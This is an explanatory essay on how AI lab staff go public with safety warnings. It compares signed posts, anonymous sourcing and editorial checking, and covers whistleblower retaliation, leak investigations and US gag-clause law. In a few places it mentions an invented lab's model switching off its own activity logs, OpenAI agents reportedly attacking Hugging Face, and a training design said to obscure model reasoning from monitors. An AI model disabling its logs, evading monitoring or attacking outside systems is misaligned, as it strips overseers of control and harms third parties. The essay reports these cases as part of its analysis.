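Current employees are easier to accuse of advertising for their company, because many of them hold shares. Axios' story appeared soon after Anthropic went public, and investors might well have been excited to read that the company had far more powerful models in reserve, though they might also have been alarmed that it could not safely sell them. Readers cannot check whether any of the anonymous sources owned shares, so that suspicion is harder to dispel for the reported story than for the signed post.

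Hamiel objects, more convincingly, that people who predict extinction seldom explain how it would happen. Even an honest speaker with nothing to sell may have no good explanation.

### Does it matter if the speaker was junior or new?

Cantrill stresses that Coxon was 27 and was not an expert on critical infrastructure, biological weapons or extinction. This is a fair reason to give little weight to Coxon's estimate of how AI might kill people. It matters much less for his claim about what AI developers believe, since a junior researcher can hear what colleagues say as well as anyone. Samuel Marks, who was more senior, added that concern increased with seniority.

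Being new can help a little, because a newcomer may notice habits that longer-serving staff have stopped questioning. But a witness who was there for years is a better source on whether a lab's safety culture has declined.

The objection about qualifications also applies to anonymous sources, but readers are less able to raise it. "One researcher" could be a team leader with ten years' experience or someone who joined in the summer. The reporter will know which, and a good one will take it into account. Critics could debate Coxon's qualifications only because he had signed his name.

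### What if advocates organised the publicity?

A researcher who has never dealt with the press has good reason to ask for advice, and AI companies employ professionals to present their side. Still, some people distrust a warning when they learn that campaigners helped promote it.

Organisation is a more serious problem if it affects who gets to speak. Suppose an advocacy group talks to 50 departing employees and helps only the most frightened one reach a large audience. The public would then see an alarming post whether or not most of the 50 were alarmed, so the post would be weaker evidence about what staff think. In the Corvane example, this might reduce the likelihood ratio from 3 to not much more than 1.

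Nobody has produced evidence of that kind of selection in Coxon's case. It could also affect a reported story if an advocacy group introduced the reporter to a dozen like-minded employees. The reporter might notice and look for people who disagreed, but readers would probably never find out.

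## What is lost when no editor checks a warning before it appears?

When nobody edits a warning, readers usually don't get the evidence behind it or the company's response. Vox's reporting on OpenAI's exit agreements in May 2024 shows how much both can add. But editors also let weak claims through, and they sometimes hold back true ones or give a source's words a meaning the source did not intend.

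### From a forum comment to a signature page

Kelsey Piper covered OpenAI for Vox. In *Reporting on tech with Kelsey Piper*, she told Patrick McKenzie she had first heard years earlier that the company made departing staff promise not to criticise it. The rumour was hard to confirm because the agreement also forbade them to mention its existence. Daniel Kokotajlo could talk about leaving because he had refused to sign.

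In a LessWrong discussion, *simeon_c's Shortform*, Kokotajlo confirmed that he had given up equity after another user suggested that donors repay some of what he had lost. He did not say whether the equity had vested, and other users could not work it out. One thought it was probably unvested equity, which people normally lose just by quitting. Another guessed that cashing out vested equity depended on signing an agreement, but was "really not confident".

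The distinction was important. A company that keeps unvested shares is following normal practice, while one that cancels vested shares is taking back pay.

Piper settled the question by obtaining the agreement. On 17 May 2024, she reported in *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can’t* that it banned former staff from criticising OpenAI for the rest of their lives, and that anyone who refused to sign it or broke it could lose all their vested equity.

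Piper had asked OpenAI for comment before publishing, as reporters normally do. She told the company exactly what she had found and asked to see the agreement, but OpenAI did not reply. After the article came out, a spokesperson said that the company had never cancelled anyone's vested equity and would not do so if people refused to sign. Piper's sources told her this was a change of policy. When she asked the spokesperson whether it was, the spokesperson replied, "This statement reflects reality."

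The next day, Sam Altman wrote on X that the exit papers had contained a provision about cancelling equity. He said OpenAI had never used it, and that he had not known about it but should have.

On 22 May, Vox published some of the hundreds of pages that former employees and others had leaked. Several had executives' signatures on them:

- Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, had signed a letter telling a departing employee to sign a release within 60 days "in order to retain" vested units.
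- Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, had signed the agreement that banned criticism.
- Altman had signed the incorporation documents of the company that handled staff equity, dated 10 April 2023. They gave OpenAI broad power to cancel former employees' units or stop them from selling.

Altman may have been telling the truth when he said he didn't know, since signing a document does not prove that he read every clause. Gizmodo went further than the evidence when it wrote that the documents suggested he did know. But the documents made his denial harder to believe, and OpenAI did not answer when Piper asked about the contradiction.

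The documents also showed a gap in Altman's assurance. Because OpenAI was a private company, staff could sell their units only at tender offers, occasional sales that the company organised. After one former employee refused to sign and hired a lawyer, OpenAI stopped warning him that it could cancel his units and told him instead that he would be shut out of future tender offers. The company could therefore make equity impossible to sell and still say truthfully that it had never taken any back.

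Much of this evidence existed because a few departing employees insisted on email when OpenAI's personnel staff encouraged them to discuss their objections by phone. In one of the resulting emails, OpenAI gave an employee seven days to sign and refused to allow another week to consult a lawyer.

| Question | After Kokotajlo's comments | After Vox's documents |
|---|---|---|
| Did people lose equity if they refused to sign? | One person said he had given his up | OpenAI had threatened several people with this, and told one that the rule applied to everyone |
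| Had the equity vested? | Readers disagreed | Yes |
| What did the agreement forbid? | Criticism of OpenAI, by implication | Criticism for life, and any mention of the agreement |
| Who had approved the terms? | Nobody outside knew | Altman, Kwon and Lightcap had each signed relevant papers |
| Was there other pressure to sign? | Nobody outside knew | Seven-day deadlines and a threat to block sales |

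Piper also asked four employment law specialists whether OpenAI's conduct was standard. One of them, Chambord Benton-Hayes, called the threat to take back vested equity "egregious and unusual". Confidentiality agreements are common at technology companies, so without this context many readers might have assumed that OpenAI's was standard.

### What OpenAI withdrew

OpenAI told Vox on 22 May that it would remove non-disparagement clauses from its standard exit papers and release former employees from existing ones, "unless the nondisparagement provision was mutual". The next day it told former staff in writing that it would not cancel their vested units, whether or not they had signed the papers, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024).

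The company might have changed the terms without Vox. Kwon told staff that his team had noticed the problem about a month earlier, and Altman said they had already been fixing it. But Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *OpenAI: Fallout* that Lightcap had signed exit papers with the old language as recently as 29 April. OpenAI went from ignoring Piper's email to releasing most former staff within about a week, so her reporting at least made the change much faster. It probably also made the change broader, since Altman had first offered to let worried former employees contact him individually.

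The withdrawal was incomplete. Mowshowitz noted that OpenAI had not promised to let critics take part in tender offers, and doubted that its statement was legally binding. The secrecy clause also caused trouble for people OpenAI had released. *Non-disparagement canaries for OpenAI* includes an account by a former employee who thought the old agreement still barred mentioning the release and wrote to the personnel department for permission before discussing it.

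The Vox story relied heavily on documents that a former employee could have posted directly. But anyone who had signed the agreement would have broken it by posting it, with millions of dollars at stake. One person's papers also wouldn't have shown whether OpenAI treated everyone this way. Piper could compare papers from several people without naming them, and when OpenAI cited its incorporation documents as the source of its authority, she read those too and found Altman's signature.

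### What tends to go wrong in a direct post

The most common fault in unedited warnings is vagueness. An editor would probably have asked Jan Leike which products had come before safety and how much computing power his team had received before publishing his thread. Leike may have had good legal reasons not to answer, but the editor could have looked for someone else who would, as Fortune did days later on the question of computing power.

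Writers also leave out context because they know it too well to notice it is missing. Kokotajlo presumably knew his equity had vested and did not think to say so. Similarly, Jacob Coxon referred to three years at two companies, which readers took to mean three years at Anthropic. A copy editor would have had a good chance of catching either omission.

A direct post also seldom includes the other side's answer, and the accused may never give one. *OpenAI #8* reports that OpenAI had not responded more than a week after Leopold Aschenbrenner described his firing on a podcast. Companies often refuse to discuss why they fired someone, but listeners could still take the silence as an admission. A reporter would at least have told readers that the company had been given a chance to respond.

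Without an editor's check, errors and outdated claims can spread widely. simeon_c recalled that Kokotajlo's estimate of his loss went viral several times. When OpenAI promised soon afterwards not to cancel vested units, people who had shared the figure had no particular reason to share the update.

### Blake Lemoine and LaMDA

Blake Lemoine's case is an older example of missing context, and it also shows the limits of editorial checking. In 2022 Lemoine, a Google engineer, came to believe that LaMDA, a chatbot system the company was developing, was sentient. On 11 June he posted a transcript on his blog in which LaMDA's replies included claims to be a person and to fear being turned off.

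The transcript was weaker evidence than it looked. Lemoine and a collaborator acknowledged that they had joined parts of several conversations and edited their own questions. Near the start, Lemoine told LaMDA he assumed it wanted more people at Google to know that it was sentient. A language model learns from human writing to continue a conversation plausibly, so it is likely to produce replies that fit such an assumption whether or not it has feelings.

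The *Washington Post* carried Lemoine's claim the same day. Its reporter, Nitasha Tiku, included Google's response that its ethicists and engineers had reviewed his concerns and found that the evidence did not support them. She quoted outside researchers who explained why people see a mind behind fluent text. She also asked LaMDA whether it thought of itself as a person, and it replied that it did not. Lemoine told her that it had assumed she wanted a robot because she had never treated it like a person.

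That exchange is probably the most informative part of the story. If LaMDA would claim or deny being a person depending on how someone approached it, neither answer was good evidence about its inner life. People who read only the blog post could not compare the two answers.

Still, the *Post* published a poorly supported claim and gave Lemoine a far larger audience than his blog had. Newsrooms often publish a claim because it is striking that a particular person believes it. Tiku's checks gave people who read the whole article good reasons for doubt, but many others saw only a headline about an engineer who thought a machine had come to life. Google, which had already suspended Lemoine for breaking its confidentiality rules, fired him the following month.

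### What editors get wrong

A reporter has to compress an hour of conversation into a few sentences, and can lose a distinction the speaker cares about. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the methods behind modern AI, left Google in the spring of 2023 and explained why to Cade Metz of the *New York Times*, whose article appeared on 1 May. Hinton wrote on Twitter that day that Metz had implied he left so he could criticise Google. He said he had left so he could talk about AI's dangers without considering the effect on the company, and added, "Google has acted very responsibly."

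Metz's article reported that Hinton had not wanted to criticise Google or other companies publicly until he had quit. That is close to what Hinton said, but readers could easily take it as a sign that criticism was coming. The article did not accuse Google of recklessness, and neither man seems to have invented anything. But readers could have drawn the wrong conclusion about whether Google was behaving responsibly, and Hinton had to post directly to correct it.

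Editors also choose what a story is about before anyone has been interviewed. Piper told McKenzie that several former *New York Times* staff said its technology reporters were expected to look for misconduct to expose. She thought this went beyond normal editorial direction, though other *Times* journalists told her they had felt no such pressure. Her account is second-hand and she is a journalist at another outlet, so it deserves some caution. A departing researcher with a mixed opinion of a lab might still reasonably worry that only their criticisms would appear.

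Legal review can remove true statements. A newspaper's lawyer asks whether the paper could defend a sentence in court, and what that would cost. In 1995 the CBS programme *60 Minutes* recorded an interview with Jeffrey Wigand, a former research executive at the tobacco company Brown & Williamson, who accused it of misleading the public about nicotine. Wigand had signed a confidentiality agreement. CBS's lawyers feared that the company would sue the network for inducing him to break it, and that November the programme aired without his interview. CBS broadcast the interview the following February, after the *Wall Street Journal* had published his testimony from a lawsuit.

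Like Wigand, departing AI lab staff have usually signed confidentiality agreements, so a cautious newsroom could hold back their warnings too. Going to another outlet might help, since in Wigand's case a second outlet was willing to publish what the first had held back.

Editors also sometimes let mistakes through. McKenzie recalls that Vox once tweeted that the coronavirus would not become a deadly pandemic, then deleted the tweet. Four years later, Vox reported correctly on OpenAI's exit agreements. A newsroom's reputation is a reason to expect careful work, but it can't replace looking at the evidence for a particular story.

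### Can readers and rivals do the checking afterwards?

Susan Fowler, a software engineer, posted *Reflecting on one very, very strange year at Uber* on 19 February 2017, about two months after leaving the company. Although she published it on her own website, it received more scrutiny than most newspaper stories.

She wrote that on her first official day with her team, her manager propositioned her over the company's chat system. She took screenshots and reported him. The personnel department told her it was his first offence, but she later met other women who said they had reported the same man before she joined. She also wrote that women made up over 25% of her part of the company when she arrived in November 2015, and 3% of more than 150 engineers on her last day.

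An investigator could follow up on nearly every sentence in Fowler's post. Uber would have had any chat logs and earlier complaints, and it could count its own engineers. Fowler did not name the manager, but the company could easily identify him. By contrast, an investigator would first have to define what "safety culture has taken a back seat" means.

Within a day, Uber promised an investigation, as WGBH's *Uber will investigate sexual harassment claims by engineer* (2017) reported. It hired Eric Holder, a former US attorney general, to lead the inquiry, and the law firm Perkins Coie to look into individual complaints. A source told the Los Angeles Times (2017) that by June Perkins Coie had examined 215 complaints, and that Uber had fired 20 people and taken no action in 100 cases.

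These numbers do not prove that Fowler's story was accurate. The 215 complaints came through a hotline that Uber set up after her post, and the inquiry into her complaint was still open when Uber announced the firings, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Uber cleans house to repair its tainted brand image*. Her story got better support later from the federal agency that enforces laws against workplace discrimination. The agency found reasonable cause to believe that Uber had "permitted a culture of sexual harassment and retaliation", and Uber agreed to a $4.4 million settlement, as Fortune's *Uber to pay settlement to end federal sex harassment probe* (2019) reported.

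Fowler had an advantage over a researcher worried about a dangerous model, because she could be specific without revealing a company's test results. But she suffered for going first. MPR News' *Uber whistleblower takes on Silicon Valley, armed with Stoic philosophy* (2020) reports that she believed people working for Uber had followed and investigated her, and that her main advice to others was to document everything.

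Most direct posts do not lead to a federal inquiry. They depend on weaker checks, and each works only in some circumstances.

Colleagues can reply to a warning quickly, and they know things that outsiders do not. Evan Hubinger and Samuel Marks confirmed within hours that Coxon had described AI developers' fears correctly. But colleagues are not always free to reply. Before Vox's reporting, nearly everyone who could have confirmed Kokotajlo's account from their own experience had signed a promise not to mention the agreement, so readers could infer almost nothing from the lack of supporting voices.

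Company rebuttals are most useful when they are specific enough to test. Piper could compare the documents with OpenAI's claim that it had never cancelled vested equity and with Altman's claim that he had not known about the clause. Reporters can't do the same with a general statement that a company takes safety seriously.

Community Notes are short corrections that volunteers write for posts on X. The platform shows a note only after people who usually disagree with each other have rated it helpful. The best-documented example here is a note that, according to Mowshowitz, appeared under Altman's apology after Vox published the leaked papers. The volunteers could correct the company's direct post because a newsroom had already found the evidence.

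Notes usually arrive late. Isaac Slaughter and colleagues found in a 2025 study of the system that a note cut later reposts by nearly half, but cut reposts over a post's lifetime by only about a tenth, because most of the sharing had already happened. Coxon's first post got about nine-tenths of its views within two days, so even an excellent note on the third day would have missed most of the post's audience. Volunteers can also do little to check a judgement, or a claim about what executives say in private.

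**Later reporting** is slower still, but it can uncover evidence that none of the others can. When Platformer wrote about the complaint that Microsoft had skipped testing GPT-4 in Bing, it could only record the company's denial. Microsoft later retracted that denial in a statement to the *New York Times*. But reporters have to choose which claims to pursue, and they are unlikely to investigate a post that attracts little attention, even if it is true.

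### Documents first, name later

Frances Haugen, a product manager at Facebook, combined editorial checking with a public identity by using them at different times in 2021. The main steps were:

1. Jeff Horwitz, a *Wall Street Journal* reporter, contacted her in late 2020. Over the following months she copied tens of thousands of pages of internal research and discussions, and she left Facebook in May.
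2. On 13 September the *Journal* began a series of articles based on the documents, without naming her.
3. On 3 October she revealed her identity on *60 Minutes*. By then her lawyers had also filed complaints with the US financial regulator.
4. Two days later she testified to a Senate subcommittee.
5. Later that month, a group of other news organisations published their own stories from copies that her lawyers had given to Congress with some details blacked out.

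Readers therefore saw the evidence about three weeks before they learned who had supplied it. When Haugen testified, Facebook pointed out that she had worked there for less than two years, managed nobody and never attended a decision-making meeting with top executives. Coxon faced similar objections about his short time at Anthropic, which had some force because readers were relying on his word. Such objections did much less damage to Haugen because the most important claims came from Facebook's own researchers.

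According to one slide in the documents, Instagram, which Facebook owned, made body image issues worse for one in three teenage girls. Facebook replied that the figure covered only girls who already had such issues, and published the slides with its own notes. This was a fair correction to the headline, but the finding was still worrying. Because the research was public, other people could judge how much the correction mattered.

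Because Haugen gave her name, she could explain what the documents meant, answer senators' questions and say what she wanted Congress to do. An anonymous source can do these things only through a reporter.

Coxon also went to the *Journal* first, but he offered no documents, and he began posting within minutes of its story, which gave the public almost no time to consider his claims before considering him. An AI researcher who wanted to follow Haugen's approach more closely would need records that outsiders can understand and enough time for a newsroom to study them. Horwitz and his colleagues had months, but a warning about a model that a lab plans to release next week could not wait that long.

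## What does a speaker risk by giving up anonymity?

People who sign a warning risk their next job, their privacy, their contact with former colleagues, and any equity the company can still cancel or block. Staying anonymous reduces these risks, but a company can often work out who talked without the reporter's help, and it can also suspect the wrong person.

### What named speakers lose

An employer can find a signed warning with one search, and a former manager may refuse to give a reference. The best-known AI critics have nonetheless done well. Jan Leike joined Anthropic within two weeks of his thread about OpenAI, and Leopold Aschenbrenner started an investment fund that managed more than $1.5 billion by the following year. But both had rare skills, and the public is less likely to hear about critics who couldn't find work.

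A speaker's equity is at risk mainly when the company knows who the speaker is. OpenAI could threaten to exclude a former employee from share sales because it knew he had refused to sign its exit papers, but it could not have made that threat to a source it had not identified.

A named speaker also invites questions about their private life. After Jeffrey Wigand accused Brown & Williamson, investigators working for the tobacco company compiled a 500-page dossier on him, which its representatives offered to reporters. The *Wall Street Journal* checked the allegations and found scant or contradictory evidence for many of the serious ones. Susan Fowler believed that people working for Uber had followed her. Jacob Coxon had a milder experience. Strangers argued online about his shares, his months at Anthropic and who had helped him.

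A named critic usually stops learning what happens inside the company. They lose access to documents when they resign, and former colleagues may stop talking to them for fear that contact with a public critic will look like leaking. An anonymous source who keeps their job can also tell a reporter about the next problem.

### What happens to whistleblowers' careers

Estimates of retaliation depend heavily on how researchers find whistleblowers. The sociologists Joyce Rothschild and Terance Miethe surveyed whistleblowers across the United States in the 1990s, and 69% said they had lost their jobs or had to retire, while 64% said employers in their field had blacklisted them. The economists Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales studied alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. In 82% of the cases with a named employee, that person reported losing the job, quitting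 under duress or having their responsibilities significantly changed.

The US Merit Systems Protection Board, which hears federal employees' complaints, found a lower figure when it surveyed the federal workforce in general. In both 1992 and 2010, about a third of those who thought their agency had identified them as the source of a report said they had faced threats or reprisals.

Researchers who look for whistleblowers tend to find those who suffered most. The Board's surveys avoided that problem, but they included people who had reported something minor to a supervisor. The situation of an AI researcher who publicly accuses a lab is probably closer to the fraud cases, except that a lab cannot fire someone who has already resigned. The most relevant number for departing staff is therefore the 64% who reported blacklisting, though it is shaky because rejected applicants seldom learn why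 they were rejected.

In *Resignation in Protest* (1975), Edward Weisband and Thomas Franck studied 389 resignations from senior US federal posts between 1900 and 1970. Only 34 of the officials, about 9%, protested publicly. Many of the others may have had nothing to protest about, so the figure doesn't show that fear kept them all quiet. But Weisband and Franck found that Americans who protested seldom held comparable office again, whereas British ministers who resigned in protest often returned to government.

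One likely reason is that a British minister who resigns remains a member of Parliament, with a salary, a platform and allies, while an American appointee who resigns has no similar position to return to. A researcher with savings and several possible employers is more like the minister, and one who needs a new job quickly to keep a visa is more like the appointee.

### How much protection does a reporter's promise give?

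Reporters usually keep their promises of anonymity. The *New York Times* never revealed which Trump administration official wrote the anonymous essay it published in 2018. The writer, Miles Taylor, named himself two years later, and in 2025 President Trump ordered an investigation of him.

Newspapers sometimes break promises of confidentiality, though. In 1982 Dan Cohen, who was working on a political campaign in Minnesota, gave reporters court records about a rival candidate in return for confidentiality. Editors at two newspapers overruled their reporters and printed his name, and his employer fired him that day. In 1991 the US Supreme Court allowed his claim against the newspapers to go ahead, and he eventually received $200,000.

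A reporter who keeps every promise to a source still can't stop the employer from investigating. Suppose a newspaper reports that an unreleased model at Corvane, the invented lab, twice switched off its own activity logs. Only 60 of Corvane's 2,000 employees had permission to open the memo about it, and the company's file-access records show that 15 of them did so in the month before publication. The article also repeats a remark from a small meeting that only four of those 15 attended, which leaves Corvane with four suspects.

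A real investigation in 2017 went much the same way. *The Intercept*, a news site, obtained a classified report from the US National Security Agency and showed the government a copy to check that it was authentic, which helped investigators find the source. The agency found that six people had printed the report. One of them, a contractor named Reality Winner, had been in email contact with the site from her work computer.

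AI labs employ people to look for leaks. According to Zafar's *OpenAI Fires Members Of Team Responsible For Preventing Software Theft*, OpenAI has had an "insider risk team". Its job included keeping model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from reaching outsiders.

Narrowing a list of suspects can also mislead. If exactly one of Corvane's four talked and the company has no evidence favoring one suspect over another, firing one at random would be a mistake three times out of four. The company might suspect whoever complains most about safety, even if a quieter colleague was the source. The source might also be a fifth person who heard about the meeting from a friend. And if investigators search four people's accounts, they may find that someone broke an unrelated rule.

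### The OpenAI dismissals of October 2026

Gizmodo cited a 1 September 2026 report by The Information, a technology news site, that OpenAI had partly developed its Astra model with a technique that can improve an AI system but obscure its reasoning. Kahn reported in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI's Astra model* (2026) that outside experts had warned the design could make future agents harder to monitor.

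After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, the company let two independent groups, METR and Redwood Research, examine internal records. A letter that Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) published on 9 September cited a *New York Times* report that OpenAI had dictated the terms of this audit and provided data on only one week of the operation.

On 1 October the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had dismissed three researchers. The company said they had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures", according to CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information* (2026). The *Journal* reported that they had allegedly shared some of it with an outside group that evaluates AI models.

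The first version of the *Journal*'s story named nobody. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Parts Ways With Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak, WSJ Reports* (2026) recounts that the *Journal* later identified Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, citing anonymous sources. Anonymity protected those sources, while the story publicly linked the three researchers to an accusation they had not yet answered.

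Korbak had been METR's technical contact at OpenAI, and Balesni had also worked on the Hugging Face investigation. Wang was a program manager on the safety team. All three had spoken publicly about AI's dangers in September, according to Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Fires Three Researchers Over Alleged Sharing of Sensitive Information* (2026). Balesni put the chance that AI could kill all humans at more than 10%. Korbak wrote that he was "quite unhappy with much of what OpenAI does" and very happy to be allowed to say so.

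On 8 October the fired OpenAI researchers posted a four-page letter to the company's safety oversight groups, and each also wrote a personal account on X. NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) and Forlini's *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (2026) describe what each researcher said.

| Researcher | Reason OpenAI gave, by the researcher's account | The researcher's answer |
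|---|---|---|
| Korbak | The way he communicated with METR; nobody gave him details or put anything in writing | "Talking to METR was my job" |
| Balesni | He spoke too much to outside safety organisations, which he took to imply leaking | He never shared the company's intellectual property |
| Wang | She accessed an executive's email | OpenAI had given her access for recruiting, and the IT department had not removed it when she asked |

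In the letter they denied telling The Information about the problem of monitoring Astra and denied any wrongdoing in their dealings with METR. They urged OpenAI to keep its models' reasoning open to monitoring and to honour its promise to host outside auditors. They also worried that their dismissals "may be used to justify ending OpenAI's work with METR", and that abrupt firings were making colleagues afraid to speak.

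OpenAI replied the next day that the decisions "were not about raising safety concerns or speaking out". BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI researchers say they were fired over safety warnings* (2026) reported that the company alleged a breach of trust beyond what the three had disclosed. OpenAI told NPR that each of them had violated its policies more than once and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. It also said it agreed with their recommendations and was finalising contracts with outside assessors.

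Some of these statements could be true at the same time. A description of an internal test can be sensitive without being intellectual property, so Balesni might have broken a rule without sharing any intellectual property. He says in a co-written letter that he took care "to remove sensitive details from materials before sharing them", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), but OpenAI may have disagreed about what was sensitive. Korbak could have been doing his job in a way that policy forbade. Wang's explanation accounts for her access to the inbox, but the dispute may be about whether she used it after the recruiting work ended.

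The researchers' strongest evidence of a pretext is that OpenAI gave them so little detail, even in private. If the violations were clear, the company could have described them to the researchers in writing. But employers often avoid written explanations on legal advice, and they have good reasons not to publish evidence against former staff.

Public criticism alone seems an unlikely reason for the dismissals. Other OpenAI safety staff called for a slowdown in September, and the company's chief scientist had described racing ahead at all costs as absurd. A conflict over how much outsiders should see is more plausible, given what Korbak and Balesni say OpenAI told them. But nobody has shown publicly whether either of them broke a rule, or whether OpenAI would have overlooked the same conduct by someone less outspoken. METR, which could clarify what it received, declined to comment on the firings.

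There is also no proof that the leak to The Information led to the investigation. OpenAI did not publicly accuse the three of being the source. The three raised the subject themselves in a letter responding to "various versions of events circulating" among staff.

The denial by Korbak, Balesni and Wang shows how an unsigned leak can harm people who had nothing to do with it. Someone who did not talk to a reporter has no document to prove it. The Information's reporters presumably know whether the denial is true, but clearing the three would shorten the list of suspects and make the real source easier to find. The reporters' promise to protect their source therefore leaves everyone else under suspicion, and the three had little choice but to answer under their own names.

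### Leopold Aschenbrenner's dismissal in 2024

OpenAI had previously fired two researchers, Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, over an alleged leak. Woo and Palazzolo reported the dismissals in April 2024 in *OpenAI Researchers, Including Ally of Sutskever, Fired for Alleged Leaking*, citing one unnamed person. Silicon UK noted that the company had investigated internally, but it was unclear what the two had supposedly leaked.

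Journalists began to guess what Izmailov and Aschenbrenner had allegedly leaked. The Decoder pointed to an earlier leak about Q*, an OpenAI project on reasoning, and thought it fitted the two men's jobs, since Izmailov had worked on reasoning and Aschenbrenner's team worked on safety. Nearly two months later, Aschenbrenner said on a podcast that the alleged leak was a planning document he had shown to outside researchers. If he was right, The Decoder had linked him to the wrong leak because of his job.

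Like Balesni, he said that he had removed sensitive material before consulting outside researchers, and that OpenAI had treated this as a breach of trust. Perhaps safety researchers and OpenAI's management disagree about what staff may discuss with outsiders, though people accused of leaking also have an obvious reason to describe their conduct this way.

Aschenbrenner also said someone at OpenAI had admitted that his security memo got him fired, a more damaging claim than any the three researchers made. Zvi Mowshowitz argued in *OpenAI #8* that, if this was true, OpenAI had apparently retaliated against a whistleblower. Korbak and Balesni said OpenAI had objected to how they dealt with outsiders, which is a less direct admission. But Aschenbrenner's account was his only evidence of the conversation, and OpenAI disputed it.

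The three researchers answered together within a week, which made it easier for reporters to present both sides while the story was still news. However, their accounts are not three independent pieces of evidence about OpenAI's motives, because they wrote the letter jointly and each knew mainly what the company had told them.

### Can a speaker stay partly anonymous?

Unnamed signatures on an open letter show readers that current employees agree with it without revealing which ones. The June 2024 letter had eleven signers from OpenAI and two from Google DeepMind, according to Platformer. All six who withheld their names came from OpenAI, so the company could narrow the possibilities to its own large workforce. Unnamed signers also depend on the organisers to keep their names secret, and they leave the named signers to answer questions from reporters and critics.

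Someone who posts under the same pseudonym for years can build a reputation. But readers cannot easily confirm that the person works at a lab, and the person's writing style can help reveal who they are. In 2012 the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan and colleagues tested software that compared anonymous text with the writing on 100,000 blogs. It correctly identified the author in more than 20% of cases. Modern language models can probably do better, and a company trying to identify an employee would have far fewer candidates.

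Staff can also sign under their own names in large numbers, which makes it impractical to punish everyone. In November 2023, about 700 of OpenAI's 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave unless the board that had fired Sam Altman resigned. Altman returned within days. But the signers were supporting the executive who would be their boss if they won, so their safety is weak evidence of what would happen to staff who opposed him.

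When nearly everyone signs a letter, the people who don't can stand out. Outsiders soon noticed that only five of the ten people who wrote one OpenAI interpretability paper had signed the 2023 letter, although one of the other five had already left the company. A letter meant to attract many signatures also tends to leave out specific accusations, because many people have to accept its text. The July 2026 letter, for example, made only a mild request.

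Signing a letter with many other people protects a signer only from being punished for signing. According to the researchers' October letter, Wang coined the term "pacing," which the July letter used. She says OpenAI dismissed her over a matter involving an executive's inbox, and other people's signatures could not protect her from that.

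## Can a former employer sue someone over a public warning?

A US company can sue a former employee over a public warning, and its best claim is usually for breach of contract, because a true statement can still break a promise to keep quiet. A defamation claim is much harder to win. As of early December 2026, no AI lab appears to have sued anyone over a public safety warning, but Meta's pursuit of a former policy director shows how such a case could go.

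### What the company would have to prove

A company suing over a **confidentiality agreement** has to show that the agreement is valid and that the speaker revealed something it covered, even if the information wasn't valuable. To collect much money, the company would also have to show a loss. That can be hard, so it may instead ask a court to order the speaker to stay silent. The speaker's usual defence is that the information was already public.

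To win a claim under a **non-disparagement clause**, the company needs to show only that the clause is valid and that the former employee made a critical statement. Truth is no defence, so the former employee has to challenge the clause itself, for instance by arguing that a statute voids it or that the company forced them to sign. Employees often agree to these clauses in exit papers, in exchange for severance pay. Someone who leaves without signing anything may never have made such a promise.

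**Trade secret misappropriation** includes revealing a trade secret without permission. Under the federal Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016, a trade secret is information that the company has taken reasonable steps to protect and that is worth money because competitors don't know it. An engineer can be liable for posting a secret even if they earn nothing from it. If the disclosure was wilful and malicious, a court can add a penalty of up to twice the damages. The main defence is that the information was not secret, or was of no use to a rival. The law doesn't normally cover information that is merely embarrassing, such as evidence that a lab broke a promise.

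To win a **defamation** claim, the company must show that the speaker made a false and damaging statement of fact about it to someone else. A large AI company that argues publicly about safety would probably count as a public figure. If so, it would also have to prove that the speaker knew the statement was false or seriously doubted it.

### When is an opinion really a factual claim?

In *Milkovich v. Lorain Journal Co.* (1990), the US Supreme Court refused to give opinions a separate exemption from defamation law. After a fight at an Ohio high school wrestling match in 1974, a local columnist wrote that everyone who was there knew that one of the coaches, Michael Milkovich, had lied about it under oath. The newspaper defended this as opinion. The Court asked whether the column stated or implied something that evidence could prove false. It decided that the accusation of perjury met this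 test, because a court could compare what Milkovich had said on different occasions.

Adding "in my opinion" to an accusation doesn't make it legally safe. If a former employee of Corvane, an invented lab, writes "In my opinion, Corvane faked its test results," that is still a factual claim. "Corvane's leaders treat safety as a box to tick" is probably too vague to prove false, unless the rest of the post implies something specific.

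A speaker can make an opinion safer from a defamation claim by giving the true facts behind it, because readers can then see how the speaker reached it. But a departing researcher's facts are often confidential, so disclosing them could cause the researcher to lose a breach of contract case.

### California's protection against weak lawsuits

A company can hurt a critic with a lawsuit it expects to lose, since defending one is expensive. California, where OpenAI and Anthropic are based, has an anti-SLAPP law to deal with this. (SLAPP stands for "strategic lawsuit against public participation".) It works in two steps:

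1. The critic asks the court to strike the claim and shows that it arises from speech on a public issue.
2. The company must then produce enough evidence that it could win. If it cannot, the court throws the claim out.

Evidence-gathering normally stops while the judge decides, and a critic who wins can recover legal fees from the company.

California's anti-SLAPP law is much more useful against a defamation claim than a contract claim. In *Navellier v. Sletten* (2002), the California Supreme Court said that the law could apply to contract claims, but that someone who had validly agreed not to speak had in effect waived its protection. Federal courts in California do not apply the law to federal claims, including those under the Defend Trade Secrets Act. Many employment contracts also require private arbitration, where the critic may not be able to use the law.

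### Which gag clauses are unenforceable?

US labour law gives most employees, but not managers, the right to discuss working conditions together. In a 2023 case called *McLaren Macomb*, the National Labor Relations Board, which enforces that law, ruled that an employer had broken the law merely by offering staff severance agreements with broad confidentiality and non-disparagement terms. The Board's membership changes with the presidency and its rulings often change too, so the decision is unreliable protection for a departing researcher. A complaint that a safety team lacked resources might count as discussing working conditions, but a prediction of human extinction probably would not.

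California restricts exit agreements more directly. Under a law in force since 2022, these agreements cannot stop people from discussing workplace conduct they reasonably believe is unlawful.

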